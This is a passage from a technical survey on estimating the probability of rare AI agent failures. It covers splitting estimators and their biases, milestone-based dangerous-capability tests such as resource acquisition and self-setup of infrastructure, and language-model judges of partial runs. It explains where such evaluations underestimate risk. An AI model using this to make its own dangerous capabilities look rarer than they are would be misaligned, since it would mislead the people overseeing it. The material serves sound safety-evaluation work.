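Apparent bias shrinks with more repetitions, because the rare large estimates eventually appear in the right proportion. If an estimator is actually biased, its expected value is wrong, so averaging more repetitions does not remove the error.

A small change to the email example produces true bias. Suppose a trajectory can reach level 4 only by passing levels 1 to 3, and the evaluator looks for leaks only among trajectories that reached level 4. A leak by the hidden route never reaches level 4, so the evaluator never counts it. The estimate now averages 10⁻⁶, and averaging a million repetitions would give a result very close to that figure.

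Bréhier and colleagues rule this out by requiring every state in which the event has occurred to score above the top level. The evaluator can then ignore the trajectories that splitting drops, since none of them can contain the event. Their general estimator works without this requirement. It keeps each dropped trajectory with the weight it had when it was dropped, and adds up the weights of all trajectories in which the event occurred. For an agent, this means running the failure check on every finished trajectory, whatever its score.

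The opposite mistake is to count every trajectory above the top level as a failure. In one repetition with the distance score, all 20 trajectories passed the top level but only 6 reached the right well. Bréhier and colleagues multiply the estimate by the fraction that reached it, here 6/20. Without this correction, the estimate would have been more than three times as high.

Ties can cause a much larger error. Suppose the evaluator plans to drop one trajectory per round, but several share the lowest maximum score. The correct procedure is to drop all of them, copy only trajectories that went strictly above that score, start each copy from the first step at which its parent did so, and use the actual number dropped when updating the weights. On a one-dimensional problem with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, Bréhier and colleagues tried a version that always dropped exactly one trajectory.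 Its estimates averaged 1.4 × 10⁻¹² over six million repetitions, about 86 times too low, with a confidence interval of only about 4% either side.

They used an unusually large time step to make this error visible. The error disappears as the step shrinks, because a particle's scores then rarely tie. But an agent's scores may tie constantly, as they do with the email score, which has only five values.

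Stopping unpromising runs early is another source of true bias. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1996), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: Analysis of Simple Cases*, calculated this bias for a single queue with 20 levels, in which customers arrive at half the rate the server can handle. If the evaluator discards every run that falls five levels below its starting point, the estimate is about 20% too low. Discarding runs only after they fall ten levels reduces the error to 0.4%.

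The evaluator can also save computation with Russian roulette, a technique described in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation* (Rubino and Tuffin, 2009). When a run has fallen back, the evaluator stops it with probability r and otherwise multiplies its weight by 1/(1 − r). This leaves the run's expected weight unchanged, so the estimate stays unbiased.

### Why the sample variance reveals neither error

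Evaluators usually judge an estimate by its sample variance, which measures how far the repetitions lie from their own mean. In the hidden-route example, nearly all the true variance comes from the 1% of repetitions that produce an estimate of 10⁻³. The true standard error of an average of twenty repetitions is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. If all twenty miss the hidden route, the estimate is too low and the calculated standard error is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, some 280 times smaller than the true one.

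When an estimator is truly biased, its sample variance may be accurate and still not reveal the bias. The variance measures the spread around the estimator's own average, not the distance from that average to the true probability.

A low sample variance can even be a sign that the evaluator's samples are missing one of the routes to failure. Rubino and Tuffin show this with importance sampling, a related method that makes failures artificially common and weights the samples to correct for it. Their system has four components that fail and get repaired, and it can break down through two equally likely sequences of failures. The sampling scheme leaves one of these sequences rare. The parameter ε controls how rare a breakdown is, and each estimate uses 10,000 samples.

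| ε | True probability (approximately) | Estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.37 × 10⁻⁶ | 34% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁸ | 76% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.95 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 9.95 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.5% |

When the samples include an occasional breakdown by the neglected sequence, the reported error is large and the interval contains the true probability. Once those breakdowns stop appearing, the reported error drops to 1.5% and the estimate settles at half the true probability. In Rolland and Simonnet's experiments, the variance of the linear score followed the same pattern, peaking near the changeover and returning to normal once the simulation stopped sampling the upper route.

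### Comparing estimates from different scores

Bréhier and colleagues recommend estimating the probability with several scores and adding repetitions until the confidence intervals overlap. This check follows from their theorem, which implies that every score gives the same average if the implementation is correct. They also suggest varying the population size and the number of trajectories replaced per round. At β = 13, the intervals for their three scores still did not overlap after six million repetitions, and they took this as a sign that the estimates were not yet reliable.

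The check works best with scores that favour different routes. Besides x and the distance from the left well, Bréhier and colleagues tried a score based on closeness to the right well, which also favours the lower route. At β = 10, they removed the 1,000 largest of the six million estimates for each score. The remaining estimates averaged 0.9 × 10⁻¹¹ for closeness to the right well, 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ for x and 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for distance from the left well. An evaluator who compared only x and closeness to the right well, and missed the rare large estimates, would have found that the two scores agreed closely on a value about six times too low.

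In the email example, a second score that also begins when the agent opens the salary folder would probably give the same estimate as the first, 10⁻⁶. A score that responds to outside addresses or old attachments could reveal a route that builds up over several steps. It could not help with the hidden route described here, because the agent's first action raises the chance of a leak from about one in 100,000 to certainty, leaving no prefix in between for the evaluator to copy.

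For such failures, the evaluator can rely only on the number of starting trajectories. Twenty repetitions contain 20,000 starting trajectories. If none of them leaks the file without passing through the levels, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of such a leak is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 150 times the reported estimate of 10⁻⁶.

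## Hand-built milestones in dangerous-capability tests

The email score from the first section is a list of milestones that a person writes before the test. Researchers at Google DeepMind used the same idea in 2024 to estimate how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. In these tests, completing the task counts as the failure event because it is the rare bad outcome.

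### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) introduced the four-step method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* for tasks that agents at the time almost never completed.

1. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a starting state in which a person has already done all the earlier work.
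3. The evaluator runs the agent ten times from each prepared state and records how often it passes the milestone.
4. The evaluator multiplies the pass rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task.

The product has the same form as in splitting, with the milestones as levels. In splitting, though, the evaluator starts later runs from copies of the agent's own prefixes, so a run can start from level 3 only if the agent has already reached that level. A person sets up the starting state in the milestone method, so the evaluator can test the last milestone even if the agent has never passed the first.

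According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone of a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues assumed a uniform prior for each milestone's pass rate and reported an upper limit, at 97.5% credibility, of less than one in 2,700 for the chance that a single complete attempt succeeds. With this prior, ten failures give each pass rate a posterior mean of 1/12, so the posterior mean of the product is 1/12⁴, about one in 20,700. The upper limit is higher because it allows for pass rates above their means.

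Most of this precision comes from multiplying the milestone estimates. Forty failures at the whole task, with the same prior, would give an upper limit of about 8.6%, more than 200 times higher. The result also depends on the number of milestones. Eighty failures spread over four milestones would give a posterior mean of about one in 230,000, while the same 80 spread over eight would give about one in 430 million. The evaluator can therefore lower the estimate by a factor of more than 1,800 by dividing the task more finely, even if the agent has never passed a milestone.

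An evaluator can avoid prepared states by counting stages within complete runs. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for agents that find their way out of one building and into another, defines each stage's rate as the number of runs that passed that stage and all earlier ones, divided by the number that passed all the earlier ones. The intermediate counts cancel, so the rates multiply exactly to the overall success rate, whether or not the stages are independent. But direct sampling gives the same number, so the evaluator gains no precision. The rate is also undefined for any stage that no run reached. Counted this way, "Implement paper" would have a rate of zero at the first milestone and undefined rates at the other three.

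### Checking the product against complete runs

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone method on ten harmless tasks that agents complete often enough for direct sampling to work. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and involved running Python code, using a terminal, or solving logic and maths problems. The researchers picked tasks whose steps build on one another, which should favour the method.

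They used GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 for four, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. They started each milestone run from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, rather than from a state prepared by hand. This makes their version a form of splitting, close to the fixed-population variant.

They also showed that with N runs per milestone, the variance of the product is never more than that of an estimate from N complete runs. Splitting has the same advantage over direct sampling.

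The table compares the milestone estimates with two rates from complete runs. The first counts only runs in which the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order. The second counts every run with the right final answer.

| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Every milestone in order | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice (2) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
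| Debug a script and use its output (2) | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Time to run to the Moon at marathon pace (2) | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence scripts (3) | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle (3) | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders (5) | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales spreadsheet (2) | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci calculation (3) | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
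| Freon volumes (2) | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling (8) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The estimates were good when success meant passing every milestone in order, with only one rate outside its interval. But seven of the ten rates lay above the upper limit when success meant a correct final answer. Some of these seven are weak evidence that the estimates were too low. The Collatz rate, for example, exceeds its limit by less than a percentage point, and a rate from 100 complete runs has a standard error of about four points. The gaps for the scavenger hunt, the food sales and the freon task are much too large to be due to chance.

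The milestone estimates average 44%, the ordered rates 46% and the final-answer rates 58%. Most of the shortfall is the gap between the last two, which comes from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. In the marathon problem, for example, the researchers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. They think this will be a bigger problem in open-ended tasks such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent could sensibly begin in many places.

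This is a bias of the kind described in the previous section, so more runs per milestone don't remove it. The evaluator stops a run when the agent misses a milestone, and so never sees a right answer the agent might have given later. Letting such runs finish and counting their successes at their weight, as in that section, would remove the bias from Højmark's version, where every run descends from one of the agent's own starts. A state that a person prepared has no such weight, because nobody knows how often the agent would have reached it.

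Starting states can also distort the estimate. In the task of modifying a program twice, only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and nearly every run that continued from them failed. When the researchers instead started the second milestone from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose from about 0.1% to 4.3%. Neither figure matches the 1% success rate in complete runs, but that rate comes from a single success in 100 runs and could easily be several times too high or too low. The email example had the same problem, because two prefixes can be at the same level and have very different chances of going further.

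The rarest event had the largest relative error, with a final-answer rate 30 times the milestone estimate. This may not be a coincidence, and the events of interest in dangerous-capability tests are even rarer.

When an agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues use a human expert. At each step the model proposes several continuations, ranked by probability, and the expert picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i, the estimate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). The estimate therefore halves at each step even if the model's first proposal is always right. After eight such steps it is 1/256, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues obtained this estimate for the doubling task, which the agent actually solves 96% of the time. They concluded that researchers should use established rare-event methods such as weighted ensemble, which Liu and colleagues have since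 applied to language models.

### When the steps share a cause

The product can also be too low when all the runs stay on the expected route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set out the conditions, labeled D1 to D3, under which pass rates from a milestone test put a valid upper limit on what an agent does in deployment.

- D1: The agent passes the milestones in order, with no skipping and no other route to the goal. A failure sends it back to its last checkpoint, and it keeps nothing it gained since then.
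- D2: Every attempt at a milestone uses up one unit of a fixed budget, and the agent may stop at any time.
- D3: Whatever has happened so far, including anything the agent remembers, its chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the pass rate in the test.

The scavenger hunt violates D1. D3 is harder to check because it has to hold after every possible history, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show the difference with a two-milestone task. A hidden factor, fixed at the outset, is present with probability r, and every attempt succeeds if it is present and fails if it is absent. An evaluator who tests each milestone from a fresh start finds a pass rate of r for both and multiplies the two rates to get r². But an agent that passes the first milestone must have the hidden factor, so it also passes the second, and the true probability of passing both is r. If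 r is 1%, the evaluator's estimate is one in 10,000, although the true probability is one in 100. With four milestones, the estimate would drop to one in 100 million, although the true probability would still be one in 100.

For a real agent, the hidden factor could be the wording of the user's request, or a tool that works only on some machines. Splitting handles this case correctly as long as the evaluator saves the factor with the rest of the prefix. Every copy made after the first milestone then inherits the factor, so the second pass rate is 1 and the product is r.

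Without a condition like D3, separate milestone tests may provide no more evidence than the same number of tests of the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues draw this from earlier research on the reliability of software components. If the steps could depend on one another in any way, the forty failures at "Implement paper" would support an upper limit of about 9% by the formula they cite. The difference between 9% and one in 2,700 therefore depends on an assumption that the test doesn't check.

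Even a weak dependence matters when each step is rare. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write out the two-step case. If the steps succeed with overall probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two steps that each succeed half the time, a correlation of 0.1 raises the probability that both succeed only from 25% to 27.5%. For two steps that each succeed 1% of the time, the same correlation raises it elevenfold, from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Even a correlation of 0.01 would double that 0.01%, and an evaluator would need a very large sample to detect a correlation that small.

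Negative correlation makes the product too high. If one step succeeds exactly when a coin lands heads and the other exactly when the same coin lands tails, the product is 1/4, but the true probability that both succeed is zero. The few available measurements mostly point to positive correlation. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts and observes the results, Lin and colleagues found that success at one step was positively correlated with success at earlier steps for both models they tested. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the separate rates was always too low. In chains of linked questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. They suggest that the dependence is stronger in ALFWorld because later steps there directly use the results of earlier ones. If so, it should also affect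 agents that work on real files and servers.

### How many attempts a clean record covers

The first section's limits of 169 and 10 attempts come from the "Implement paper" record. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derived them by assuming that D1 to D3 hold and allowing the agent a 1% chance of completing the task. An attempt here means one try at one milestone.

The first step was to find how high the pass rates could be without making forty straight failures implausible. If all four rates equal p, the probability of that record is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 1/40, for 97.5% confidence, gives p = 0.088.

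If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. Within B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could start, and the probability of a streak starting at any one of them is at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. The total probability stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts, because failed attempts leave fewer places for a streak to start.

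If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs any four successes, consecutive or not, to complete the task. At the same pass rates, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the record covers only 10 attempts. In 100 attempts, an agent that keeps its progress completes the task about 98% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an agent that always restarts.

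The difference also determines how large a test the evaluator needs. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that, over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, the chance of completion is at most one in 10,000. If failures erase all progress, this takes about 1,200 runs without a single success. If the agent keeps its progress, it takes about 16 million such runs. The required number of runs grows as the fourth root of the number of attempts if failures erase all progress, as the square root if there is one checkpoint halfway, and in direct proportion if the agent keeps its progress.

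Agents that save files and notes probably keep more of their progress than they lose. For example, an agent that rents a server and then fails to install a program still has the server. In that case the larger figure is the relevant one, and no evaluator is likely to carry out 16 million runs.

### Turning milestones into a score

To use milestones in splitting, the evaluator has to combine them into one number. This was easy in the email example because the four levels come in a fixed order. Most agent tasks have checklists whose items an agent can complete in various orders, and the evaluator can combine them in several reasonable ways.

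*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) compares four metrics on KNOWS, a benchmark in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each of its 110 tasks has four to nine checkpoints, each made up of several smaller steps. The table shows each metric's score for one slide deck and its average for Comet, the best-performing agent.

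| Metric | How it is computed | One slide deck | Comet's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every step is correct, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Average successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with every step correct | 0.14 | 35.4% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | Share of correct steps in each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints | 0.54 | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | Share of correct steps in the whole task | 0.59 | 64.7% |

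The deck counts as more than half finished on the two most generous metrics, but Gill and colleagues describe it as practically unusable because its layout is a mess.

These metrics can also put the same runs in a different order, which matters for splitting, while a change of scale alone would not. Suppose a task has a six-step checkpoint for renting a server and a two-step checkpoint for installing a model on it. Three unfinished runs have each completed six of the eight steps.

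| Run | Server steps | Model steps | Successful checkpoints | Checkpoint fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| C | 5 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The evaluator copies A and B with a level at 0.5 on the first metric, and B and C with a level at 0.6 on the second. The runs all tie on the third. None of the three metrics accounts for how hard the remaining steps are, which determines the chance of finishing. If the missing server step in C is a payment that the agent can hardly ever make, C is the least promising run even though its checkpoint fraction is the middle score.

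Such reversals also occur in the benchmark's results. GPT-5.5, given a text description of each web page, completed 20.6% of checkpoints in full, while Claude Opus 4.7, given the text and screenshots, completed 16.7%. By step fraction, however, Claude scored slightly higher, at 39.1% to GPT-5.5's 38.0%.

A milestone score can summarize a run fairly and still be a poor predictor of whether the agent will finish. *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 813 tasks in the video game Minecraft, each with up to four milestones. Simple rules check the milestones in the game, for example whether the agent has a certain item in its inventory or has entered a certain area. People watched recordings of Claude Opus 4.6 and rated its performance from 1 to 5. Runs that passed every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs that passed none averaged below 3.

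The agreement is real but coarse, since complete success and complete failure are only a little over a point apart on a five-point scale. The rules had also already passed a human screening. Ju and colleagues used language models to write the tasks and milestones, a practice discussed in the next section, and people then rejected about a fifth of all the tasks, and a third of those with four milestones, because of a faulty rule, a wrong order of steps or a poor scene.

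In Minecraft, milestone rates were far higher than completion rates. On tasks with four milestones, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 53% of the milestones but completed only 12% of the tasks. Across all tasks with several milestones, GPT-5.4 passed slightly more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43% against 41%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 9.8%). The two measures therefore rank these models differently, though the differences are small enough to be partly chance.

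### The case for milestones

Hand-built milestones have advantages over more elaborate scores. Anyone can read the list and object to an item. The checks usually test the state of the environment rather than the agent's writing, so an agent can't pass a milestone just by claiming to have reached it. Most checks also take little compute, because a script that looks for an attachment or an inventory item doesn't need another language model call.

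Writing the milestones takes more work. Gill and colleagues estimate that each KNOWS task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, including writing the program that checks it. These programs combine fixed rules with language-model judgements and agreed with a human expert on 82% of 100 sampled decisions. A typical task has about 25 steps, so at that rate four or five verdicts per task would be wrong.

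A flawed list of milestones is much safer as a progress score for splitting than as a set of steps whose pass rates are multiplied. In the milestone method, a wrong verdict on a milestone changes a pass rate and with it the estimate. Splitting is unbiased whatever the score, so a wrong verdict only makes the estimate less precise, as long as a separate, reliable check decides whether the failure event occurred. The same is true of milestones in the wrong order or a route missing from the list, although these can also cause severe apparent bias.

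Milestones can also show where agents get stuck, which helps the evaluator decide where to put the levels. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed ten checkpoints along a security task in which an agent has to find a piece of information, take a series of other actions and then use the information. An agent passed a checkpoint only if the evidence appeared in its run, such as in a command's output, so trying the right action wasn't enough.

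Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in 5 of 15 runs. The checkpoints showed that nine of the ten failed runs never found the information, so most failures were not due to trouble remembering it. In many of those nine, the model kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring another. Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the model a hint about which service was which. In 87 matched pairs of runs, 95.4% of runs with the hint found the information, compared with 65.5% of runs with an irrelevant message of the same length. Across the whole study, 205 of the 210 runs that found the information completed the task.

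For this model, finding the information would be an informative milestone. Almost all runs that reach it go on to finish, so an evaluator using splitting would gain almost nothing from copies made after that point and would do better to place the levels earlier, among the steps that lead to the discovery.

Shao and colleagues repeated the study with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same task, hint and checkpoints. This time the hint made the model less likely to find the information, and finding it no longer reliably predicted completion. More of the failures came after the model had found the information, where an evaluator of the older model would have placed no levels. Shao and colleagues could see the change because both models completed the task often. On a task like "Implement paper", which no run completed, an evaluator would have no successful runs from which to learn that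 the milestones had stopped tracking progress.

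## Language models as judges of partial progress

A hand-built list of milestones takes hours to write and covers only the routes its author thought of. A language model can read and score any prefix, even one on a route that nobody listed. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. In the email example, a judge might give credit for the outside auditor on the thread, which the hand-built score does not count.

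### From a judgement to a number

The evaluator first decides what the judge reads. For splitting, this is the prefix, meaning the task and all the actions and observations so far, perhaps with read-only access to the agent's files. Leaving out part of this record can hide failures. According to *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that reads only the user's request and the final reply can't detect faults that leave the reply unchanged, but the same model can detect them when told to check each step.

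The judge must not read anything after the prefix it is scoring. This rule is easy to break in adaptive splitting, where the evaluator often has finished trajectories before choosing which ones to copy. Suppose all runs share a prefix from which one run in ten fails, and a judge that has read the endings gives high scores only to the failures. The evaluator replaces those endings with new continuations from the prefix and keeps the harmless endings of the other runs. Only one in ten of the new continuations fails, so the estimate averages 1% instead of 10%.

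A judge's marks also vary from call to call. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight calls to estimate the judge's expected mark. If the calls are independent, this cuts the variance of the noise to an eighth. Averaging also gives the score more distinct values, so fewer prefixes tie. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible mark can compute an average from a single call. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that this often works better when the judge doesn't reason in writing first, because reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one mark.

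Averaging eight calls can't remove an error that the judge makes in every call, such as treating every address on a familiar thread as internal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same judge was consistent with itself 86% of the time, but different judges agreed only 76%. The evaluator should also store the average with the prefix, so that the prefix's score doesn't change when the procedure returns to it.

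The last step is to fit the marks to observed failure rates. The evaluator runs a batch of prefixes to the end and fits a curve, a method known as Platt scaling:

P(failure | mark s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

The evaluator chooses the numbers a and b so that the curve matches how often runs with each mark failed. If the batch contains no failures, the evaluator can fit the curve to a more common event, such as reaching the next level.

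### Looking bad and being likely to fail

The question put to the judge can matter more than any of this. Consider two unfinished runs of the email agent.

- In run A, the user wants to send staff a holiday reminder. The agent has opened the salary folder for no reason and attached the file to a draft. It has then written that this was a mistake and that it will delete the draft.
- In run B, the user wants to send the month-end documents to everyone on a thread. The agent has made no mistakes so far. However, one address on the thread belongs to an outside auditor, and the month-end folder contains the salary file.

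| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| "How bad does this look so far?" (0 to 10) | 8 | 1 |
| True chance of a leak | 0.1% | 30% |

With a level at 5, the evaluator copies run A and ignores run B. It is better to ask the judge for the probability of the specific failure event, as in "How likely is this run to end with a sent message that has the salary file attached and at least one outside address?" The judge may still get the answer wrong, but this wording directs it to the addresses.

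In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two questions can differ. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent on real software bugs and restarted the agent from many points in each run, with about 331 restarts per run. The fraction of restarts that succeeded from each prefix estimates the chance of success from that point, which is one minus the probability of failure. Four judges also read the finished runs and marked the first mistake in each.

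At 107 of the 162 steps that the judges marked, the measured chance of success didn't drop. Sixteen restarts on each side of a step can miss a small drop, but the mismatch is too common for that to matter much. The largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through a run, usually while the agent was only reading files. In one run, a file search at step 6 looked harmless but led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none in 32. The two newest judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

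The study shows that an evaluator shouldn't use marks for visible mistakes in place of a forecast. Judges may still be able to forecast, since these judges were asked to find a mistake rather than predict an outcome.

The same caution applies to judges that grade every step, which researchers call process reward models when used for training or for selecting runs. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or harmful to the task, and compared 20 models with the experts. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning on, matched 81.6% of the step labels, while two experts labelling independently agreed on 89.1%. It correctly identified the first error, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The models they examined most closely labelled steps helpful too often.

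An evaluator could add up such labels to get a progress score, but mistakes are only weakly related to failure. In one of the four sets of tasks, 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct. The labels also measure progress on the user's task, which can be quite different from progress towards the failure event. In run B, every step helps the user until the agent leaks the file.

### How well judges rank unfinished runs

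In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked judges directly for the probability that an agent would succeed. Agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, a judge built on the same model as the agent read the run so far and gave its estimate. The researchers prompted the judge to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the cause of the problem and whether it seemed confused.

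The table gives the average estimates and the AUROC, which is the chance that a random successful run gets a higher estimate than a random failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
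| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Judges that reviewed the finished code were also overconfident, with average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. The estimates fell during the runs, but about equally for successes and failures. Claude's average passed the true rate of 27% between the second and third checks, but its AUROC was 0.52 at both checks, barely better than chance.

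Levels depend only on how the score orders the prefixes, so a judge's AUROC matters more here than the accuracy of its average estimate. Suppose three prefixes have failure probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. A judge that gives them 90%, 80% and 70% greatly overestimates all three but ranks them perfectly. If it gave all three 0.37%, its average would be correct, but the scores would be useless for splitting because they wouldn't rank the prefixes.

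Bad calibration is also easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's reviews of finished code and reduced the average gap between stated and observed success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. Platt scaling keeps the marks in the same order, so it can't correct a bad ranking. Calibration still matters if the evaluator uses the marks to decide how many copies to make.

Even these AUROCs probably overstate how well the judges would guide splitting. Each run was on a different task, so a judge could do better than chance just by telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help when the evaluator is comparing prefixes from a single task. Judges that saw only the task and the code, before any attempt, reached 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. The samples are also small, and the reported confidence intervals for similar figures extend about 0.12 or more in each direction.

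An agent's confidence in its own work is also a poor guide midway through a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. The average AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. They attribute the difference to agents changing direction, which happened in 87% of runs on one benchmark. An agent's confidence in a line of search is of little use once it has abandoned that line. If judges have the same weakness, their scores will be most reliable near the end of a run, when the evaluator has least to gain from copying it.

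In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge, without any training examples, the risk that an agent would fail within three steps. On four benchmarks, the model ranked partial runs no better than a simple anomaly detector and far worse than a small network trained on the outcomes of past runs. The next section covers scores learned from past runs.

All of these studies involve failures common enough to count. For a rare event, the judge has to distinguish a prefix with a one-in-a-million chance of failure from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and its estimate for both may well be "under 1%".

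### Models that pick the milestones

Another approach replaces one large judgement with several small ones. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses four model roles to judge agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. The selector reads a finished run, picks milestones and describes what each should have changed on the screen. The verifier checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after the step. The reviewer looks for missing or lenient milestones and sends them back for another round. The final judge then decides whether the run succeeded.

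The system was tested on 1,409 runs, about half of them successful. Fixed rules determined each run's true outcome. The table shows the results with Qwen3-VL-235B, the model that did best. Precision is the share of runs the system labelled successful that were successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that it labelled successful.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
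| Full system | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| No selector: checks every step | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| No verifier: assumes every milestone passed | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| No reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| No final judge: every milestone must pass | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% |

The full system's accuracy averaged 81.6% over eight models. A judge given only the last two screens averaged 73.9%, and a judge that checked the screens in turn until one seemed to meet the goal averaged 62.8%.

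The last row of the table shows that 95% of successful runs failed at least one milestone. If these milestones were used as levels, a rule that required all of them would miss those runs. The milestone tests in the previous section had the same problem on a smaller scale, when agents found the right answer by an unexpected route.

OS-Themis is built to judge outcomes. Using it as a progress score would require changing how it picks milestones, because its selector reads the whole run and writes a different list for each run. An evaluator could instead have a model write a single list before the test, then apply the verifier to each new step. The verifier needs only the screens before and after that step, so it works on an unfinished run.

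### Guiding the copies or deciding the outcome

Splitting can use a language model judge to choose which prefixes to copy and to label which finished trajectories are failures. Errors in choosing prefixes make the estimate less precise, but mislabeled trajectories change what it measures.

Suppose that at some point in a task, 1% of prefixes are dangerous, with a 10% chance of ending in a leak, and the other 99% have a chance of 0.01%. The true probability of a leak is about 0.11%. A noisy judge flags 80% of the dangerous prefixes and 10% of the others. The evaluator replaces each flagged prefix with ten copies that each have a tenth of its weight, and lets the rest run on. A script checks for leaks at the end. On average, the leaks have these weights:

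- From dangerous prefixes that the judge flagged: 0.8% × 0.1 = 0.08%
- From dangerous prefixes that it missed: 0.2% × 0.1 = 0.02%
- From all other prefixes: 99% × 0.0001 = 0.01%

The total is 0.11%, and it would be the same whatever the judge's error rates, because copying never changes the expected weight. The judge's errors make the estimate noisier, though. With 1,000 prefixes, the relative error is about 95% without copying, 60% with this judge and 49% with a perfect one. If the judge missed every prefix on some important route, the estimate would also have the apparent bias described earlier.

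Now suppose the judge replaces the script. It recognises 80% of leaks and wrongly reports a leak in 1% of harmless runs. The estimate then averages

0.8 × 0.11% + 0.01 × 99.89% ≈ 1.09%

This estimate is ten times too high, and the bias is true rather than apparent. Nearly all of the error comes from false alarms, since missed leaks alone would make the estimate only 20% too low. The relative error grows as failures get rarer. If the true probability were one in a million, the same judge would still give an estimate of about 1%.

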